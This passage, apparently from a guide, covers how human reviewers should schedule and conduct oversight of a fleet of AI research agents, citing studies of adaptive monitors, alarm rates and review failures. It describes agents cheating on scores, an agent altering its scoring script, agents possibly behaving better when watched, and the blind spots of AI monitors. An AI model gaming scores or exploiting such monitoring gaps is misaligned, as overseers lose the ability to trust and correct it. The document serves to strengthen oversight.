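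Averaged over three of the models, the share with the raw record fell from 67% for the shortest third of the sessions to 42% for the longest third. The average session was about 54,000 tokens, and a research program with 40 agents would produce far more than that in a day. These were programming sessions, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they give no reason to expect 90% detection. At 50% detection and the same false-alarm rate, only 1.5% of the example program's alarms would be real.

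After an alarm, the team also has to decide whether the agents may keep working while someone considers it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if they do, other work may already depend on the step that caused the alarm by the time someone decides to stop them. In the example program, the agents would run another 160 experiments during a 12-hour wait. Almost all the alarms are false, so pausing all 40 agents after each one would cost far more than it saves. Pausing only the agent that caused the alarm costs about $120 for 12 hours, or roughly $2,800 a week for 23 alarms. A 15-minute check within the hour is much cheaper, so it is worth having someone on call.

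### An adaptive schedule for coding agents

Besides holding unscheduled reviews after alarms, a team can change the schedule itself, meeting less often while things go well and more often after trouble. The best test of this idea so far comes from Wang and colleagues. They compared fixed intervals and showed that struggling coding agents benefit from frequent checks while healthy ones hardly need them. Their system, Cadence, tries to detect during a run whether the agent is struggling.

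A step is one round of the coding agent's reasoning followed by one action. Cadence works as follows:

1. An AI monitor makes its first check at the agent's fifth step.
2. It reads what the agent has done since the last check, together with the action the agent proposes to take next.
3. If the agent is on track or has made only minor slips, the action goes ahead and the monitor adds some advice. The next interval is two steps longer, up to a maximum of 20.
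4. If the agent is stuck, keeps repeating a failed approach or is about to make things worse, the monitor discards the proposed action and the agent tries again with the monitor's guidance. The interval returns to five steps.

In a run where every check goes well, the monitor checks at steps 5, 12, 21, 32 and 45. A monitor that checks every five steps would make nine checks by step 45. If the check at step 32 went badly, the next would come at step 37.

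Wang and colleagues tried Cadence on 300 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A bug counted as solved if the project's tests passed afterward. The coding agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the monitor on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without a monitor, the agent solved 17.0% of the bugs. The best fixed schedule, a check every five steps, raised this to 34.0%, and Cadence raised it to 42.3%.

They also tested LivePlan, a monitor that steps in when the agent's actions match certain patterns, such as going round in a loop. With it, the same agent solved 26.7%. In an earlier trial of LivePlan, 152 of the 300 attempts failed, and in 35 of those LivePlan never stepped in. In these 35, the agent had changed the wrong part of the code, written faulty logic or fixed only part of the bug. These errors don't produce an unusual pattern of actions, which is all LivePlan checks for. An agent that builds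 a week of research on a mistaken premise probably wouldn't produce one either.

The gap between 42.3% and 34.0% overstates the benefit of the adaptive schedule. Besides timing its reviews adaptively, Cadence let its monitor discard a step, while the monitors on fixed schedules could only give advice. Wang and colleagues ran further tests to separate the effects of these two differences.

| When the monitor checked | Solved, with advice only | Checks per task | Solved, when the monitor could also discard a step | Checks per task |
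|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 33.3% | 20.8 | 45.7% | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 34.0% | 10.1 | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | 26.3% | 6.0 | 33.3% | 5.1 |
| Adaptive | 35.0% | 6.8 | 42.3% | 5.9 |

Once the monitor could discard steps, checking every five steps did as well as the adaptive schedule, and checking every three steps did slightly better, although that difference could be due to chance. Nearly all of Cadence's lead over the best fixed schedule came from what the monitor could do at a check.

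The adaptive schedule led to as many solved bugs as checking every five steps, with about a quarter fewer checks. The timing of the checks also seems to have helped, since checking every seven steps used almost as many checks but had a solve rate 9 percentage points lower. If the result carried over to a team whose reviews cost $2,000 each, the team would save about $2,000 for every four reviews it would otherwise hold.

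It probably would not carry over unchanged to human review of research programs. The monitor was an AI that could read a few steps in moments, and the runs lasted only dozens of steps. Bug fixing has a clear goal, and tests show whether the agent reached it. The monitor was also a more capable model than the agent it supervised, and reviewers of advanced research may not have that advantage.

The agents were also not the newest, and the gain shrank with a better one. When the coding agent ran on GPT-5-mini, which solved 48.3% of the bugs unaided, Cadence raised that to 53.0%, a gain of 4.7 points instead of 25. GPT-5-mini also finished in about half as many steps, which left fewer chances to intervene. With a second coding program, Moatless, Cadence solved 39.7% and LivePlan 35.3%, a gap that could be due to chance.

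Wang and colleagues sorted 284 failed Cadence attempts by cause, leaving out those that ran out of steps. In 141, the monitor misread the problem or gave poor guidance, and in 120 the agent didn't follow good guidance properly. Only 23 ended before the first check, so a better schedule would have fixed few of these failures. This suggests that once a research team's reviews are reasonably frequent, extra time may be better spent reading more carefully or confirming that the agents did what the last review asked.

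### When to lengthen the interval, and how far

A team could use the same rule for its direction reviews. It might start with a review every two days, add a day to the interval after each review that leaves the direction unchanged, and return to two days after a review that changes it. The danger is that the interval also grows when reviewers miss a problem.

Cadence shows that lengthening the interval between checks too quickly can reduce the number of bugs solved. When the interval grew by six steps after each good check instead of two, there were 1.5 fewer checks per task, but the share of solved bugs fell from 42.3% to 34.0%, or 25 fewer bugs. With growth of four steps, the share was 37.0%.

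Suppose the example program is on course after a review and goes off course at a rate of 0.1 per day. Two days later, there is an 18% chance that it has gone off course. A clean review lowers that chance to zero if reviewers catch every problem, but only to 10% if they catch half. In the second case, the rule would leave one in ten programs that had just passed review running in the wrong direction for three more days.

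Even with perfect reviewers, a short clean record is weak evidence that a program rarely goes off course. After t clean days, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of going off course is about 3/t per day. A cautious team could use that limit in the formula for the interval, so that the interval lengthens only as the evidence improves. The table compares this approach with the rule that adds a day after every clean review, using the example's costs of $2,000 per review and $10,000 per day off course.

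| Clean reviews so far | Clean days so far | Highest rate not ruled out, per day | Interval the record supports | Next interval if each clean review adds a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.33 | 1.1 days | 5 days |
| 5 | 20 | 0.15 | 1.6 days | 7 days |
| 10 | 65 | 0.046 | 2.9 days | 12 days |
| 14 | 119 | 0.025 | 4.0 days | 16 days |

The add-a-day rule sets an interval about four times as long as the evidence supports. After 65 clean days, the program would run for 12 days and spend $120,000 before anyone reviewed its direction again. Planning for the highest plausible rate is deliberately strict, and a team with clean recorded runs of the same kind of program can count those days too. But the supported interval grows only with the square root of the number of clean days, so doubling the interval takes four times as many.

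Missed problems make this even slower. If each review has an independent 50% chance of catching a wrong turn, reviewers still find most wrong turns within a few reviews, so a long clean record is almost as informative as it would be if they caught every one immediately. But each wrong turn lasts three times as long on average before reviewers find it, so supporting a four-day interval would take about 360 clean days instead of 120. Few research programs will run that long, so a team that doubts its reviewers should keep its interval short.

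The most serious failures are often rare, and a clean record is the weakest evidence against rare failures. If a program makes a disastrous choice once in 200 days on average, it has a 90% chance of getting through any 20 days without one. Under the add-a-day rule with no limit, the interval would grow to about 20 days by day 200, so reviews would be further apart than at any earlier point around the time the first disaster was expected.

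So the interval needs a maximum that doesn't depend on how well the program has gone. Cadence also has a maximum, but only 1.7% of its checks reached it because most runs ended first. A research program, however, can run long enough to reach its maximum and stay there. One way to set the maximum is to decide how much unreviewed work the responsible people could accept losing. If that is $50,000, the example program should never go more than five days between reviews, even after a year without problems. A program that could cause lasting harm while off course needs a shorter maximum, because the lost money would be the smaller part of the damage.

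A lack of alarms is not a good reason to review less often unless someone has tested the monitor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a monitor set up last quarter can look the same yet send people different cases than it used to. A team can test its monitor by planting known problems, such as a changed metric or a leaked test answer, and counting how many it catches. The test should include the kinds of problem the monitor is likely to miss. A small test leaves a lot of doubt even when the score is good. If the monitor catches 18 of 20 planted problems, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

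Agents might also behave better while reviews are frequent and worse once the interval is long. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions designers that agents may adapt when they know they are being evaluated, but it does not present this as a measured result. A team can hide the schedule from the agents and read work from the middle of long intervals as well as from the last day.

Shortening the interval is less risky than lengthening it, because at worst it adds some unnecessary reviews. After a review that changes the direction, the next should come sooner than usual, since the correction may not have worked. If wrong turns cluster as failures did on some supercomputers, the next review in the example program should come after about one day. The interval should also return to its starting length whenever the team changes the agents' model, their workflow or the research question,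 because the clean record comes from the program as it was before the change.

Based on these considerations, the example program might use the following schedule, which nobody has tested on research. Reviews start two days apart. After a change of direction, the next review comes after one day, and if it is clean, the interval returns to two days. Every 30 clean days, the team recalculates the interval from the record and lengthens it only if the result is longer, up to a maximum of four days. At that pace, a program with no earlier record would need 120 clean days to reach the maximum, and many programs will have finished by then.

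## Combining the triggers and holding the review

Dates, spending limits, results and warning events each miss problems that another would catch, so the example program can use several triggers at once:

1. People hold a direction review two days after the last one, or once the agents have spent $20,000, whichever comes first. Both figures follow from the interval formula.
2. They also hold one when the program reaches a milestone they named in advance.
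3. After a warning event, one person looks into it for 15 minutes and calls a direction review only if the problem seems real, since most alarms are false.
4. Publishing, releasing model weights, changing the monitoring and deleting anything without a copy always need prior approval.
5. Every direction review restarts both the two-day clock and the $20,000 budget, whatever caused it.

The last rule stops reviews from piling up. If the program reaches a milestone on Tuesday evening, the team moves Wednesday's review forward instead of holding two.

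Nobody seems to have tested this combination on a research program, but existing systems use parts of it. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a mode in which an agent decides after each cycle whether to pause for a person, for example when the possible next steps are incompatible. Runs in this mode are also limited to five cycles by default, compared with 20 when the system works alone. Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* that their agents completed 636 experiments on a company's recommendation models in about 25 days, without a human requesting each one. People still had to approve deployment and any change the agents proposed to their own tools, instructions or stored memories. The example team could add such changes to its prior-approval list, because a new instruction affects every later experiment.

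### A week at the normal pace

Suppose the team also gets about 23 alarms a week, which take six hours in total, and four requests for prior approval, which take an hour each. Direction reviews take 35 hours a week on average. Together, these take 45 of the reviewers' 60 hours, leaving 15 for checking individual results.

In the following week, something goes wrong on Thursday.

| Time of review | What triggers it | Spent since the last review | Decision |
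|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Date and budget together | $20,000 | Continue |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Date and budget together | $20,000 | Continue |
| Thursday, 3 p.m. | An agent changed the scoring script | $12,500 | Redirect |
| Friday, 3 p.m. | One day has passed since a change of direction | $10,000 | Continue |
| Sunday, 3 p.m. | Date and budget together | $20,000 | Continue |

Without the warning, the team would have found the changed script on Friday morning, after another $7,500 of spending. The warning adds only one review to the week, because Thursday's review replaces the one due on Friday morning. But five reviews take 50 of the reviewers' 60 hours, and the alarms and approvals take the other 10, which leaves no time to check individual results.

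Somebody also has to work on Sunday. The team could instead allow a longer gap between reviews at weekends and run only 29 of the 40 agents from Friday afternoon, so that the $20,000 lasts until Monday morning.

### A week at four times the pace

Suppose the program spends $40,000 a day. The agents use up the budget every 12 hours, so the two-day limit never triggers a review. If alarms and approval requests rise with the number of experiments, they take 23 and 16 hours a week, respectively. Direction reviews take another 140, for a total of about 180 hours a week.

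The reviewers hold reviews at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on Monday and Tuesday. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday they have spent 40 hours on these reviews and about 11 on alarms and approvals. They have nine hours left, but the next review needs ten.

If the cluster refuses new jobs until a person releases the next $20,000, the agents stop after doing $80,000 of work in two days and wait for the other five days of the week. At the normal pace, they would have done $70,000 of work that week.

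The team can slow the agents until the reviewers can keep up, narrow what the agents may work on, find more reviewers, or raise the budget and accept more waste. The table assumes that agents go off course at a constant rate per experiment, that reviewers catch every wrong turn, and that reviewers stop checking individual results.

| Choice | Pace | Reviewer hours a week | Spending between reviews | Wasted share | On-course work a day |
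|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept more waste | 4× | 60 | $140,000 | 46% | $21,500 |
| Slow the agents | 1.3× | 60 | $20,000 | 9% | $12,000 |
| Narrow the scope | 4× | 60 | $140,000 | 16% | $34,000 |
| Add reviewers | 4× | 180 | $20,000 | 9% | $36,000 |

More reviewers are worth their pay. Compared with accepting the waste, the extra 120 hours cost about $3,400 a day and add almost $15,000 worth of on-course work a day. But the team would have to triple in size, and the new reviewers would have to be able to judge the research.

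The figure for narrowing the scope depends on an invented assumption that the off-course rate falls to a quarter when the agents may work only on a question with a clear score. Even with the narrower scope, work in a wrong direction would continue for days, and the agents would never try ideas outside the permitted area.

A team gets nearly twice as much on-course work by accepting the waste as by slowing its agents down. But if it worries about what the agents do while off course, it can slow them the same day and speed them up again as reviewers join.

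### Short reviews inside longer ones

Reviews every two days can still miss a pattern that takes three weeks to form. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, because the slot is taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the secretary turns away mostly students, which the head of the group would never have wanted. A research program could drift in the same way if the agents dropped each ambitious idea for a good reason and ended up with only the dull ones.

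Their paper is a philosophical account of how people can keep control of an agent without watching each action. People write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must call a human. They then read what the agent did and revise the document. They do this during a session, at the end of each stretch of work, at longer intervals, and when the project reaches a milestone or its circumstances change. The less frequent readings draw on the more frequent ones and set the terms for them.

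Baum and colleagues do not divide powers among the levels for a research program. The example team could do it like this:

| Level | What people look at | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Session | One request or one alarm | Allow or refuse a step, pause an agent, call a direction review |
| Two days | All work since the last direction review | Continue, redirect or stop a line of work |
| Week | The week's decisions and everything the agents dropped | Move agents between lines of work, change the triggers, the interval or the prior-approval list |
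| Program | Results at a milestone, or a change in the team's aims | Change the goal or the metric, expand the program or end it |

The division is mainly meant to keep large decisions away from people who have seen only a small part of the work. Someone on call at 2 a.m. can pause an agent after looking at one alarm but shouldn't redirect the program. The weekly review can be an extra hour added to one of the two-day reviews. The argument for nesting is theoretical, and Baum and colleagues did not test it on real teams.

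### A pause that helped

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built a research loop that stops for a person and measured what happened when the person stepped in. Their agent's task was to create a benchmark, a set of test problems for other AI agents, and improve it over ten iterations. In each iteration, other models attempted the problems and five AI judges checked that the benchmark was sound. Lower scores meant a harder and therefore better benchmark, as long as the judges approved it.

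In the version with a human operator, the control software finishes an iteration and writes a review packet. The packet contains the score on each task, counts of the agent's actions and tool uses, the points on which answers lost marks, the judges' verdicts, and the locations of the full records. No model runs while the software waits for the operator's reply. The software then checks the reply, saves it as a file the agent can read but not change, and resumes the loop.

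One of these benchmarks asked models to repair bugs that quietly make AI training worse. After five iterations its development had stalled, and one model scored above 92 out of 100. Li and colleagues split the run into two copies and continued one without human input. In the other, a person gave three instructions: make the problems take hours, build them from complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade each repair by testing how the repaired code behaves.

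| Model attempting the problems | Score without guidance | Score with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1, which also created the benchmark | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron, which took no part in the loop | 83.8 | 48.8 |

The copies shared the same first five iterations, so the comparison is cleaner than most in this field. But it comes from one split of one run, on a benchmark of ten problems, and the person stepped in after the run had stalled, when help was most likely to matter. The experiment supports reviewing a program that has stalled, but it can't show how often to review one that is still making progress.

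### Going through a review

The team can adapt this design for its ten-hour reviews. The software, not the agents, should compile every part of the packet that it can take from logs and billing records. The agents add what only they can supply: the choices that most later experiments depend on, the approaches they abandoned and why, and what they propose to do next. The packet should open with the last review's decision and what the agents did about it.

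The reviewers then look at raw work that the agents did not select. AI monitors can help, but Li and colleagues found that they miss a lot of cheating. The team tested eight models on 169 records of research agents cheating on their scores, most of them made by inserting cheating into honest records. A typical record had 264 commands, one of which was a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found about 73% of the cheating commands on average, and about 30% of the commands it flagged were innocent.

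Reading commands at random works even less well. Someone who picks ten of the 264 has about a 4% chance of hitting the single bad one. It's better to choose what to check by its consequences. The reviewers can rerun the best result from scratch, inspect the unexamined choice that the most work depends on, and read the full record of one abandoned approach. Checking a few experiments at random is still useful for verifying that the agents' records are accurate.

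A score alone can hide important differences between versions. When the benchmark agent worked without human direction, one model gave each of the agent's first three versions a score of 100, although the judges rejected the first on five criteria and the third on only two. In another run, the judges considered the best-scoring version so far infeasible. The loop went back to an earlier version and later produced one that beat the infeasible version's score and passed every check.

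With the packet and the samples in front of them, the reviewers can ask:

- Knowing what we know now, would we start this line of work today?
- What would show that the choice with the most work resting on it was wrong?
- Were the tests strong enough to justify dropping what the agents dropped?
- Where did the agents have to choose because our instructions didn't settle the matter?
- Did they follow any instruction too strictly or too loosely?
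- What result would make us stop, and have we seen it?

A case in *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) shows why the question about strictness is worth asking. A person intervened four times in a research project that agents ran on an office-class computer. One intervention was the opening brief, two concerned the paper's length and presentation, and one changed the project's direction. The agents had avoided all outside software packages in the first iteration. The person sent them back to the idea stage to look for something more significant, and explicitly allowed them to add a package so they could use real observational data.

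Stopping all work during the review, as Li and colleagues did, adds little to the cost of a review when one agent works through ten iterations in sequence. With 40 agents, a halt of a few hours nearly doubles that cost, so the example team should pause only the work that depends on the choices under discussion.

Some evidence suggests that a few well-placed stops work better than many. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven levels of human involvement, from none to approval of all 23 stages, in a system that takes a research idea through to a finished paper. On ten topics, targeted input at important decisions, such as choosing the hypothesis and designing experiments, produced better papers than either extreme. The levels differed in both the number and the position of stops, so the comparison doesn't show how many stops are best.

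### Getting a decision to the agents

A short instruction may have very little effect. In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave before the run began. On a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, a one-sentence statement of intent led to a score of 84.4 for one model, compared with 90 when the agent chose its own subject with no direction. A detailed specification with a selected set of sources lowered the score to 43.5. That version added both detail and sources, so the sources may have caused much of the drop.

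A useful decision specifies the work to stop, the work to do instead, the evidence that would settle the question, and any limit that changes. For example, agents can act on "Stop tuning the filter, test it on the two largest datasets, and come back if the gain is below one point", whereas "Be more ambitious" gives them almost no guidance.

The decision also has to take effect quickly. Baum and colleagues point out that if a revision spreads too slowly, people at the next inspection will be reading work from before the change. With 40 agents and a queue of jobs, this could easily happen. The team can put the decision in a read-only file, cancel queued jobs that conflict with it, and have the software label each new experiment with the decision in force when it started.

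At the next review, people first open several experiments with the new label to see whether the agents changed course. Agents don't always follow good guidance, as the Cadence tests on software bugs showed. This check is the main reason for holding a review one day after a change of direction.

### How a review becomes empty approval

A team can hold every review on time and fill in every form without exercising any control. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". It is easiest to observe in approvals of single actions, for which OpenAI has published figures.

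OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and asks the user before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users turned the restrictions off, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI wrote a rule that allowed every command beginning with the word "python". Others approved commands they didn't fully understand, because they lacked the expertise or were tired of being asked.

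The company's remedy is a second agent that judges the requests, which makes Codex stop for a person about 200 times less often. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. The second agent approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer route in four of the seven cases and asked the user in the other three.

In separate tests with artificial cases, the second agent refused about 90% of the actions in which Codex went dangerously beyond what the user wanted. OpenAI made these measurements itself. Trębacz and colleagues caution that the system offers no guarantee and does not protect against a model that hides its intentions.

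The figures cover only action approvals. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the feature changes who reviews actions that already need approval but does not change the agent's permissions. The second agent decides whether a command is safe to run, not whether the research is worth continuing. A 99% approval rate may be sensible when most requests are for something like fetching a web page.

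A long run of direction reviews that turn up no problems would be a bad sign. If a program goes off course at a rate of 0.1 times per day, reviewers who check every two days should find a problem in about 18% of reviews. The chance that they find none in a month's 15 reviews is about 5%. A team that goes a month without changing direction may have an unusually good program, or its reviewers may have stopped looking.

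Shorter reading time is another sign that reviews aren't being done properly, although it can have an innocent cause, such as better records. If reviewers finish in two hours instead of ten, the team should check whether they still open raw experiments or read only the packet. A two-hour review costs $400, and at that cost the interval formula gives a review every 21 hours. If reviewers are skimming, the team would then hold inadequate reviews more often.

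Some systems could make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues' system has an option to pause more often at stages where the researcher tends to overrule it and less often where they nearly always approve. This saves time if the approvals are thoughtful, but if the researcher approves without reading, the system will stop pausing at those stages.

The team can test its reviewers as it would test a monitor, by having someone outside the review plant a known flaw in the work. Reviewers can also write down their own view before they open the agents' proposal, because otherwise the easiest way to finish the review is to agree with the proposal.

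### If the agents steer better than people

More careful reviews will not help if people change the direction for the worse. The most direct evidence for this worry is the comparison described at the start, in which Anthropic's best model beat the researcher's choice of next step in 64% of 129 cases. Anthropic regards this as an early sign that AI systems are getting better at research judgment, since daily research is largely a chain of such steps.

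But all 129 cases come from moments when the researcher took a detour. Suppose, with invented figures, that people take a detour at ten steps in every 100. A model that chose every step would improve about six of those ten, but if it chose worse than the researcher at a quarter of the other 90, it would make about 22 steps worse. To improve more steps than it made worse, it would have to choose worse at fewer than about 7% of those 90, and the study didn't measure that share. The model's suggestions were also never carried out.

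The sessions also dealt with problems narrower than the subject of a direction review, such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic says people are still better at picking worthwhile problems, deciding how much to trust a result and recognizing when to abandon an approach. It adds that AI systems may eventually acquire this kind of judgment, as they have other skills they once lacked.

Human steering may also add little when a run is going well. *PaperClaw* (2026) reports that the same judge gave 7.0 to both a paper from a fully autonomous run and one from a run with continuous human feedback. An autonomous run that stalled before producing any measured results scored 3.0. This is weak evidence because the two papers with equal scores were on different topics, but it fits the result from Li and colleagues, in which human guidance rescued a stuck run.

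Reviewers should be slow to overrule agents that are doing well. They can keep the agents' direction by default, change it only for a reason they can write down, and record how their changes turned out. When they overrule the agents, they can leave four of the 40 agents on the original plan for two days. That costs $2,000, the same as one review, and over time it would show whether the reviewers' changes help.

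Even reviewers who rarely improve the direction have a reason to keep meeting, because regular reviews keep them able to correct the program. People who haven't looked at it for a month will struggle to tell when agents whose judgment is usually good have made a serious mistake, and they would need days of reading before they could take over. This reason doesn't apply if the reviewers couldn't recognize a wrong direction or have no power to stop the program.

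Even with better judgment, agents would leave one kind of correction to people. Baum and colleagues argue that people learn through inspection which of their expectations they never wrote down, as when the head of the research group discovers how much she minds losing time with her students. Agents could pursue the written goal flawlessly, and the people responsible might realize only when they read the results that they had asked for the wrong thing.
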